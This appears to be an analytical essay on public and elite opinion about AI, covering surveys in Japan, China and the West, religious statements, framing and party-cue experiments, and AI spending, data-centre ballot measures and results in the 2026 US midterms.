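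Surveys give little support to the idea that Japan's religious traditions make its people more favorable to AI. In Pew's survey of 25 countries, fewer Japanese than Americans are mainly concerned about AI, but that is because more than half of Japanese choose the middle answer. Only 16% are mainly excited, the same as the median across the 25 countries. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, Japan had almost the lowest trust in AI of any country, and just 37% of Japanese were excited about it. The share willing to rely on AI halved in two years, from 43% to 21%, although Japan's religious traditions did not change in that time.

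Opinion also varies among Western countries. Swedes and Germans were about as likely as the Japanese to be mainly concerned about AI, and much less likely than Americans. The story doesn't describe well what the Japanese think of AI, though it may still be true of robots in particular, since someone can be fond of a robot companion and distrust a program that screens job applicants.

### Chinese officials and researchers on losing control

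People who share a national culture can still differ over AI risk. China's public appears untroubled, but *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, September 2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same dangers that worried researchers at Anthropic.

Two months later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that went further. It warned that AI that rapidly improves itself in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, thinks this was the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

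The essay does not show that China has adopted a policy of restraint. It did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view. Four days after it appeared, Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's official record of their meeting gives little detail. Chinese companies are pursuing the kind of self-improvement the essay describes. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies now expect AI to match people but not to go far beyond them, which would explain why they worry less about losing control.

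Chinese scientists warned about AI well before *Qiushi* did. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the same 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei endorsed. In March 2024, Zhang and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao joined Western researchers in Beijing for a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their joint statement proposed red lines for AI systems, including copying or improving themselves without human approval. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, called for a binding agreement between China and the United States, arguing that no country could survive an uncontrollable superintelligence.

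Chinese AI researchers may have more in common with AI researchers in California than with most Chinese respondents to an online poll, because both groups of researchers read the same papers and see the same test results. A shared profession can matter more than a shared nationality, at least among specialists.

### Religious reasons and party loyalty

Religious leaders have written about AI for years, often in terms that a secular regulator could accept. The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020, with Microsoft and IBM among the first signatories. Its principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed it in 2023, and Buddhist leaders were among those who signed in Hiroshima in 2024. Support from so many traditions suggests that they agree on a good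 deal, but also that the list leaves out what is distinctive about each.

Religious bodies give their distinctive reasons in texts written for their own members. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on AI and human intelligence, warns that treating a human artefact as a substitute for God would be idolatry. It also discusses researchers' concern that autonomous weapons could threaten humanity's survival. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists in October 2026 that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and that people must keep control of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. He thought that many of the right principles were already known but that the world lacked institutions, especially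 international ones, to apply them.

In a 2019 ruling for Conservative Judaism, Rabbi Daniel Nevins considered whether Jews are responsible under religious law for what a machine does on their behalf, such as work on the Sabbath, and whether a robot could fulfil a commandment. A secular ethicist might also ask who is responsible for a machine's actions, but would have no reason to consider Sabbath law.

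Evangelical doctrine gives believers a reason to oppose some uses of AI without fearing extinction. In 2019 the Southern Baptist Convention's policy arm published a statement of principles on AI, which says that only human beings bear God's image and that people must never assign technology the same worth. It also says that believers should not fear the future, because nothing people create can defeat God's plan. Someone who accepts this could, without contradiction, tell a pollster that AI will not destroy humanity and that the government should restrict it.

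It is harder to establish whether such doctrines affect ordinary believers. White evangelicals are among the most Republican groups in America, and about eight in ten voted for Trump in 2024. Other Christians include Black Protestants, who mostly vote Democratic, and Catholics, who are more evenly split. A difference between evangelicals and other Christians in a poll could therefore come from party, race or region rather than faith. A fairer test would compare evangelical Republicans with other Republicans of similar age and education. If evangelicals follow their party, they should also have become less worried about AI since 2024, as other Republicans did.

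Comparisons between countries do not suggest that religious tradition matters much. In Pew's survey, the share of people who were mainly concerned about AI ranged from 50% in Italy and 48% in Brazil to 35% in Mexico and France, all countries with a Catholic majority or heritage. The share was similar in mostly Muslim Indonesia (32%) and mostly Christian Hungary (33%).

Some religious leaders have not just followed their party on AI. In May 2025, while the Trump administration was pushing for American dominance in AI, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, who had both advised Trump, wrote to him. They supported the rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control.

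## Experiments on framing, messengers and party cues

Surveys can show that Republicans grew less worried about AI after Trump embraced it, but not that his embrace caused the change. People choose their party and their news, and whatever led them to those choices may also affect their views on AI. In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign some people to read a warning about AI and others to read nothing, so that the two groups are on average alike in party, age, religion and everything else, including traits nobody measured. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the warning must have caused the difference.

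Researchers can calculate how large a chance difference is likely to be. For a yes-or-no question, the standard error of the difference between two groups is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), where p is the share of each group that says yes and n is the group's size. With 3,000 people in each group and about two-thirds saying yes, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points, and a difference of more than 2.4 points would arise by chance less than one time in twenty.

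Most experiments on AI attitudes have tested framing, which means presenting an issue to emphasize certain considerations, such as jobs or rivalry with China. A few have varied the messenger, and hardly any have mentioned a political party.

### An invented politician on automation

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why politicians had said so little about AI when many voters seemed anxious about it. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants first wrote a few lines on how automation and AI were affecting jobs. A language model classified these answers as pessimistic (37%), balanced (23%), optimistic (11%) or expressing no clear view.

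A computer then assigned each person to one of four groups. The 3,304 people in the control group read nothing. The others read a three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to keep the country at the forefront of technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain, described both sets of effects and promised both kinds of policy. These readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue.

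Everyone was then asked whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 64% of the control group said yes. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points, compared with the control group.

| Answer | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gives job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
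| Would sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear effect |

The pessimistic statement changed about one in fifteen people's answers on whether politicians should intervene. The effect on particular policies was less predictable. All three statements, even the promise of prosperity, slightly raised support for redistribution.

The researchers used petitions to test whether people would act on their opinions. Participants could choose an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org, or none, and could follow a link at the end to sign it. In the control group 45% said they would sign one, but only about 3% of all participants did. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment measured the statements' effect only on willingness to sign. Two of the three statements reduced that willingness, which only partly supports the claim in the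 study's subtitle that politicizing AI "reduces mobilization potential". The balanced statement was one of the two, even though it made people more supportive of intervention, perhaps because hearing both sides left them unsure which petition to support.

The statements also brought the opinions of optimists and pessimists closer together. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had started out pessimistic, while the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mostly among those who had started out optimistic.

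Identity-protective cognition would predict divergence, as Kahan's team reported for nanotechnology. Part of the convergence may be a ceiling effect, since a pessimistic statement has little room to move pessimists who already want intervention. But this does not explain why pessimists accepted an optimistic statement. The effects also did not differ significantly between the political left and right.

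Battiston and colleagues report that polarization fell, by which they mean that a smaller share of willing signers chose the optimistic or pessimistic petition over the balanced one. They did not measure a gap between parties. But reading a statement made the two extreme petitions relatively more popular among people over 65, people who disliked technology and those whose jobs were most exposed to AI.

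The experiment does not test party loyalty, because the politician was invented. Readers were not told whether their own party's leader agreed, and a Republican who accepted the pessimistic statement was not breaking with Trump. The fieldwork also ended just before the election that returned him to office. In an Axios Harris poll published in May 2026, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. Trump's support for AI may have reassured some of those Republicans, but this experiment cannot show whether it did.

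### News articles, electricity and hands-on use

Longer texts seem able to change expectations considerably. In an American experiment in May 2024, some people read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for health, work, safety and education. Others read a parallel article on its risks, and a control group read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the favourable article raised expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points, while the unfavourable one lowered them by 0.80. The unfavourable article also raised support for federal regulation, but only by 0.21 points, and the favourable one had no clear effect on it.

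The comparison with the control group was not fully randomized, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article. If impatient people think differently about AI, removing them from only two of the three groups could account for some of the effect. The 1.2-point difference between the two article groups is more trustworthy because the same rule applied to both.

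Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar pattern among 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI could reduce energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100. The control group's average rating was 8.5. Compared with that, the average was 20.5 points higher after the favourable text and 29.4 points lower after the unfavourable one. Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies, also measured on a 200-point scale, rose by only 5.4 points after the unfavourable text. It fell by 4.2 points after the favourable text, but that change could be due to chance.

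Bad news had more effect than good news on demand for intervention in Battiston's experiment and on expectations in the two American ones. People may be more sensitive to threats, but the texts also differed in strength and breadth. For instance, the favourable text about energy covered only buildings, while the unfavourable one covered AI in general. The favourable text had more effect on support for a buildings policy. Support for government subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling rose by 15.4 points after the favourable text and fell by 6.3 points after the unfavourable one.

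In the two American experiments, expectations also changed more than views on regulation. This fits the survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, in which the benefit people expected from AI had little to do with whether they wanted the government to regulate it. Some of the change in expectations may be short-lived. Someone who rates AI's effect on the environment immediately after reading about Ireland's electricity will probably be thinking of Ireland, as Zaller's model would predict.

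AI ethics critics complain that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Concern about current problems remained high even after dramatic warnings, according to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities. The result is reassuring about individual readers, but it leaves open whether legislators or newspapers, whose time is limited, neglect present harms when extinction is in the news.

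Using AI can also change people's minds. Heavy users are much less negative about it than non-users, but surveys cannot show whether use is the cause. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia asked 1,041 working-age British adults to improve an email, judge two opposing arguments and answer questions about a difficult text (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). They randomly assigned about half to use ChatGPT and the rest to work without it.

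Participants told to use ChatGPT were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. They were no more afraid of losing their own jobs. Using ChatGPT therefore seems to make people more favourable to AI, which could explain part of the gap in the surveys. But everyone in the experiment already had a ChatGPT account, so the result may not apply to people who avoid AI on principle.

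The same people became more supportive of government-funded training and placed themselves slightly further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that they expected to do well themselves but worried about others. The change in ideology may be partly due to question order, since people who had just endorsed generous social policies might have felt obliged to call themselves left-wing. Still, a short exercise made people more left-wing on welfare and less keen on restricting AI, so moving left on welfare does not have to mean wanting more restrictions on AI.

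### How long the effects last

Battiston's team questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups. With roughly 750 people in each group, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so the follow-up would probably have detected a lasting effect of 6.7 points but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. Trump's election and the fall of the German government, which both happened between the two surveys, may also have outweighed the effect of a statement that people had read once.

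These experiments ensured attention by making people pass a quiz or stay on a page, whereas a voter can switch off the television. Most participants also heard only one side, but in the autumn of 2026 an American who heard Amodei call for a slowdown could hear Trump reject it soon afterwards. The balanced statement, the closest any of these studies came to a debate, raised demand for intervention less than the pessimistic statement did.

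Experiments that use a single short text may underestimate the effect of hearing a message repeatedly for months. A paid participant who reads three paragraphs has a very different experience from a voter who hears the same warning from friends, newscasters and a favourite politician.

### Whether the messenger matters

Some effective altruists have discussed the hypothesis that people decide what to think about AI by asking whether "people like me" are worried. Technically minded white men have given many of the best-known warnings, so women and others may feel that the worry is not for people like them. Surveys do not obviously support this, since women have been more supportive than men of a pause and of regulation, and more inclined to expect harm. But women might be even more worried if more of the warnings came from women, which only an experiment could show.

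Brodeur's team varied the messenger by attributing each text to either a scientific source or a news article, but this made almost no difference. The unfavourable text lowered ratings by 28.4 points when attributed to a scientific source and by 30.4 when attributed to a news article. This is a weak test of the hypothesis, though, because neither source was named, pictured or linked to a party, and the news articles were reporting scientific findings anyway.

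A messenger's politics may matter more. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Telling participants that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive, though it presumably made similar arguments either way. If the same is true of warnings about AI, a laboratory head whom Republicans regard as a Democrat would convince fewer of them, even with good evidence.

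*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) makes a broader case against relying on eminent messengers. It argues that although the 2023 statement on extinction got a great deal of publicity, there is little strong evidence that such warnings increased public interest in regulation. There was no control group of Americans who had never heard the warnings, so nobody knows how much interest there would have been without them. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) comes closer to testing the effect of such messages. Mitts and Raviv randomly varied the content and source of messages about racial bias, automation and language models, then measured support for regulating AI. Their published summary describes the design but gives no results.

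### Experiments that mention a party

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) reports a June 2024 experiment with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some read about Democratic candidates using AI to deceive voters, some read the same about Republican candidates, and a control group read nothing. All then said whether developers should immediately stop building and using powerful AI systems. In the control group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats agreed, which fits the surveys from when Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats.

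Democrats who read about deception became more willing to halt AI, whichever party was to blame. Partisans recognised that their own side had broken the rules, but they liked it no less. The experiment provides little evidence about elite cues, because participants read about parties using AI to deceive, such as candidates making deceptive videos, and not about what party leaders want to do about AI.

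Political beliefs also affect whether people trust what an AI system concludes. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) reports three experiments with 804 people, who were told about AI systems that had flagged unusual decisions. One system found that a loan manager was rejecting same-sex couples unusually often, and another that a judge was siding unusually often with people who sued polluters. Participants trusted the AI more, and were more willing to act on its verdict, when the verdict suited their politics. General attitudes to AI did not account for this. The effect need not always reflect biased reasoning, since someone who thinks that polluters usually deserve to lose has little reason to investigate the judge.

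A poll on federal pre-emption of state AI laws hints that party labels might widen the partisan gap on AI policy. *National AI Toplines* (Demand Progress, 2025) surveyed 2,257 likely voters in November 2025. When the question named no party, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said that states should be allowed to make their own AI laws, a gap of 10 points. Later in the poll, respondents read that Republicans wanted to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill and that Democrats opposed this, along with each party's argument. After reading this, 65% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans took the Democratic side, a gap of 33 points.

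This poll was not an experiment, so it cannot show that the party labels caused the extra 23 points. Everyone saw the questions in the same order, and the later question, which only 1,842 people answered, also brought in defence and economic growth. Near the end, a question that named no party asked whether states should be free to go beyond a federal minimum standard. 61% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans said yes, a gap of 23 points, which is more than twice the first gap. Either respondents still had the labels in mind or this version of the question divides the parties even without them. Demand Progress could have separated these explanations by showing the labels to a random half of respondents.

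### A trial of economic and cultural identity

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), a trial registered in August 2026, comes closest to changing identity itself. Wang, an economist at Villanova University, can change which of their identities people have in mind, though not assign them new ones. Participants first say what they expect AI to do. A computer then assigns them to one of three conditions. In the first, participants identify with an economic group and reflect on experiences connected with it. In the second, they do the same for a cultural group. In the third, they skip this stage.

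Everyone then divides $100 among four organisations that deal with different economic and social consequences of AI, and rates policies on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. If a worker who has been thinking about class gives more to retraining than a similar worker who has been thinking about culture, then identity affects which consequences of AI people care about. The best comparison is between the class and culture groups, because a difference from the third group, which doesn't reflect, might come from the act of reflecting.

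The trial was due to finish on 1 November 2026, and the registry entry gives no results. With 600 to 800 participants, it can reliably detect differences between groups only if they are at least about 0.24 to 0.28 standard deviations. The largest effect on demand for intervention in Battiston's experiment, 6.7 points, was only about 0.14 standard deviations. Wang could reliably detect that a treatment works differently on two kinds of people only if the effects differed by about half a standard deviation or more. Even if the trial finds no effect, identity could still have one as large as those in the framing experiments.

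### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly attached a party or a named leader to an AI policy, though researchers have done this for other subjects. Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied the parties' positions on a hypothetical American trade agreement, and people supported it less if their own party opposed it or the other party favoured it. But in an experiment on online speech, invented tweets by prominent politicians did little to change Americans' attitudes to free speech.

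A party-cue experiment on AI could describe a single bill, such as one requiring government approval before a company trains a much more powerful model, and give everyone the same arguments for and against it. Researchers would randomly assign each Republican to also read that a prominent Republican supported the bill, that one opposed it, or nothing about any politician. Inventing a position for Trump would be dishonest, and many people would not believe it. The right is split, so researchers could use real positions instead, with Bannon's on one side and Sacks's on the other. They would need several speakers on each side to separate the effect of a position from the effect of the person who holds it. They could do the same for Democratic respondents by using disagreements among prominent Democrats.

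The researchers should ask separately about the bill and about the chance of a catastrophe, because a leader might change what people want done without changing how dangerous they think AI is. They should also measure worldview and attention to politics beforehand. Zaller's theory predicts that people who know which side a speaker belongs to will respond most. Kahan's theory suggests that individualists will resist restrictions even when a speaker from their own side supports them.

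A further variation could help show whether party cues just change people's minds or also make them worse at weighing evidence. Half the participants would read a strong argument for the bill and half a weak one. If people told good arguments from bad when no politician was named, but stopped doing so once they knew their side's position, the cue would have made them worse at weighing evidence. Some participants should also hear a reply from the other side, and all should answer again a month later.

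Detecting a five-point effect with 80% reliability would take about 1,600 people for each version within each party. With three versions and two parties, the experiment would need about 9,400 people, not counting those needed to test the weak arguments and the replies. Battiston and colleagues recruited more than 9,400 in 2024.

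## What politicians, parties and donors have done

Nobody has yet tested experimentally whether party leaders change what voters think about AI, but the public record shows whether leaders or voters shifted first. Elite cues are a likely explanation if supporters adopted a position after their politicians did, but if politicians changed position after seeing polls or losing elections, voters influenced the leaders.

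### How an AI bill becomes partisan

State legislators began regulating AI when neither party had a position on it. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022. They name four triggers that can turn a new subject into a party fight: how a bill's supporters define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who testifies and lobbies, and which existing policy area the bill falls into. Each of these areas, which they call "subsystems", has regular participants and familiar arguments; criminal justice and insurance are two examples.

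In 2019, Idaho passed a bill on software that courts use to judge the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first defined the problem as racial bias, and opponents replied that the software did not consider race. The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, then emphasized secrecy, arguing that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias, but the amended one only gave the public access to the documents and data behind the software.

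The bill's most active lobbyist represented companies that insure bail bonds, which lose business when courts release people without bail. Republican legislators tend to listen to business, and these companies wanted regulation because AI threatened their business. Supporters also presented the bill as being about the government's use of AI rather than criminal justice. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over an algorithm that Idaho had used for Medicaid decisions, and this testimony interested some legislators who had opposed the bill. The bill had narrowly got through its first committee, but the Republican-dominated legislature passed the amended version unanimously.

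Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for moving a bill out of a policy area where the parties already fight and into a calmer one. This is easier with AI bills because AI touches so many areas. But agreement in Idaho meant accepting a weaker final law that did not require anyone to show that the software was fair. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that much early agreement was a similar "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accepted a weak law as a first step and Republicans accepted it to avoid a stronger one. In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI reviewed their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made employers report applicants' race.

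In 2021, Colorado's Democrats passed a law on AI in insurance pricing without Republican support. Civil rights and consumer groups had testified for it, and insurers against it. The next year, some Republicans voted for a law on facial recognition, even though it was stricter. That law covered schools as well as the police, and six academics had spoken for it. The comparison is suggestive, but the bills differed in several ways, so it is unclear which difference won the Republican votes. Jacobson and colleagues looked only at bills that passed, and partisanship may have stopped others from passing.

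In their survey of legislators, from late 2021 and early 2022, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. The table gives the percentage who thought the risks of a particular use outweighed the benefits.

| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans |
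|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65 | 29 |
| Policing | 51 | 18 |
| Personalised recommendations | 53 | 48 |
| Automating jobs | 30 | 18 |
| Driverless cars | 28 | 31 |

The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators and 129 replied, about 43 of them Democrats and 84 Republicans. With so few people, a gap of up to 18 points between the parties could be due to chance. The differences over weapons and policing are larger, but the survey could easily have missed real differences on the other uses. The legislators who replied may also be unusually interested in AI.

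*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of about 500 officials each in 2022 and 2023. Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI, but Republicans were less supportive of regulation and of policies on unemployment, safety and fairness. The gap appeared to have narrowed by 2023, when a majority of Republican officials supported regulation. Less than two years later, their party's president came out against it.

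### From the Senate vote to "Super Intelligence"

In May 2025, technology companies used their influence in the Trump administration to promote a budget bill clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli summary of a Politico investigation. The Senate removed the clause in July by 99 votes to 1. Nearly every Republican senator voted against this early attempt at pre-emption, though the margin may exaggerate how strongly they felt, because senators gain little by sticking with a side that has already lost.

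Trump then acted without Congress in December 2025, ordering his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal money from them (Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, *As the US Midterms Approach*, 2026).

Trump's coalition had divided over AI by then. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) quotes Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, who blamed David Sacks for the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy and urged the president to listen to religious voters, workers and child-safety campaigners. Sacks warned that a reversal of AI investment could cause a recession. Some Republican politicians sided with the populists. Doug Fiefia won his race for the Utah state Senate after months of public defiance over AI safety, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

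Democrats had not settled on a position either. In November 2025, several of their candidates won local and state elections after promising to make technology companies pay for the energy their data centres use. A month later, House Democrats set up a commission to develop AI policy "in partnership" with AI companies (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

National leaders took much clearer sides in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced in a post that he was resigning from Anthropic, and accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Within a day at least 22 elected officials, most of them Democrats, had answered his post with calls for legislation. Several were possible candidates for president in 2028, including Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois.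 Pete Buttigieg, another possible candidate, said on television that AI threatened humanity and that the government needed a "kill switch" for rogue systems. On 14 September Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax.

On 23 September Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Support for the ban did not always reflect worry about extinction. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who co-sponsored the bill in the House, told her supporters that the technology billionaires were a bigger threat to humanity than robots.

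Trump's order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" followed on 29 September. He later wrote that anyone who refused to use the new term would be "THE ENEMY!", according to TPM. That makes the term a test of loyalty, much as Kahan thinks some factual beliefs are, though people can adopt a word without changing their minds. Elon Musk has warned about AI, but he stood beside Trump when the president inaugurated the "Era of Super Intelligence", and in October he promised to rename his company SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI.

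The events of September are the best evidence that voters follow leaders. Polls taken afterwards found wider partisan gaps than polls taken before, though the earlier and later polls were conducted by different organisations. But Democratic politicians were reacting to Coxon and Amodei as much as they were leading anyone, and Democratic voters may have been reacting to Coxon and Amodei too.

### Money from both sides of the industry

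Most of the money that AI groups spent on the 2026 campaign came from people who build AI or invest in it. They funded two rival networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future, whose main donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants a single federal framework instead of state laws. Public First, founded by a former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one, wants stricter rules. Its main group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

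Estimates of total spending differ, but in both of those cited here the side that wanted more regulation spent more. Gage uses federal filings, which show $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that favour regulation, including some left-wing populist ones. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives at least $54 million for Leading the Future and, by the group's own account, more than $63 million for Public First. These larger figures may include spending that federal filings leave out, such as Leading the Future's $2 million on the race for governor of Florida.

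Much of this money paid for advertisements that contained nothing about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes generic advertisements, including one that quoted Trump's praise for a Republican in Utah and another that praised a Democrat in Oregon for standing up to drug companies. Both networks supported candidates from both parties. Voters could not have learned from these advertisements what view of AI was expected of a loyal Democrat or Republican.

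The same donors were less even-handed in their other donations. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, both mostly to Republicans. Musk spent more than $445 million, several times as much as both AI networks together, and mostly on Republicans. These donations made it easy for Democrats to present AI as a Republican industry.

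The most expensive fight was a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, was a candidate. Fortune (2026) reports that the two sides spent $27 million on the race. About $8 million of that went toward defeating Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports regulation, said Bores had been polling in single digits and the attacks had lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who told both companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

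The networks then mostly withdrew. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Their records in November are weak evidence of their influence. Forty-one of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress, but many were in safe seats. Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed won.

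Spending on candidates did not reliably win their agreement either. Byron Donalds, the Republican who won in Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation after Leading the Future had spent $2 million supporting him.

### The vote in November 2026

In the NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Seventy-six percent would oppose a new data centre in their community, and two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good.

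Few voters put AI first, though. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October poll in which less than 1% of voters named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress, and a Gallup poll in which the subject ranked tenth of eleven. Cato is a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation, but it did not run either poll. The figures do not contradict the exit poll, because a voter can call several issues major but only one the most important. Someone who had always meant to vote for the Democrat could also call AI a major factor even if it did not change their vote.

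Voters in ten states considered 41 local ballot measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Other trackers' totals differ slightly because they counted different kinds of measure.

These towns were not a random sample of America. According to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures, and people are more likely to collect signatures where a project has already angered them. But national polls found majorities against local data centres, so the measures would probably have done well in many other places, though perhaps not in 40 of 41.

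### The Democratic wave

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won control of both chambers of Congress. Many had campaigned against data centres, and the new governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had promised a moratorium on building them. Democrats had enough support to win many of these races anyway, so the results are only weak evidence that campaigning on AI helped them.

Public First's results help to separate the influence of AI policy from that of party, because it supported candidates in both parties who favoured regulation. The Democrats it backed won and the Republicans mostly lost, according to Gage. In Florida's 25th district, it backed the Republican, Scott Singer, while Leading the Future had backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. If opposition to the AI industry had been driving votes there, Singer should have had an advantage, but Moskowitz won. Most voters may not have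 known who had funded either man, so this is evidence about the effect of the money more than about voters' opinions.

Two left-wing populist groups spent money against ten candidates between them in the general election, and all ten lost. Gage acknowledges that nearly all were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans. One was a Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California, and the bad year for Republicans does not explain his defeat.

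Opposition to data centres may have changed some people's votes. Researchers writing in The Conversation (2026) surveyed 1,000 adults in August and found that opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%. Most of that lead is probably because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres in the first place. But opponents were still more likely to prefer the Democrat after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. This could mean that the issue won votes for Democrats, or that people who had already turned against Trump also turned against what he was promoting.

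CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Party evidently mattered more to them than this issue.

### Electricity bills and AI risk

People can oppose a data centre without having any opinion about AI. When The Conversation's researchers asked people for their reasons in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% the quality of life nearby and 10% utility costs. General distrust of AI or the industry came up in 13% of answers. The most common kind of ballot measure in the Midwest capped a project's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and such a cap would apply whether or not the data centre was used for AI.

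Keith Durkin, who directs a civic institute at Ohio Northern University, told FOX 2 Detroit that Ohioans in cities, suburbs and farming communities were equally worried about electric bills (*How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026). People share this concern whatever their worldview, which might explain why the data center issue crosses party lines so easily.

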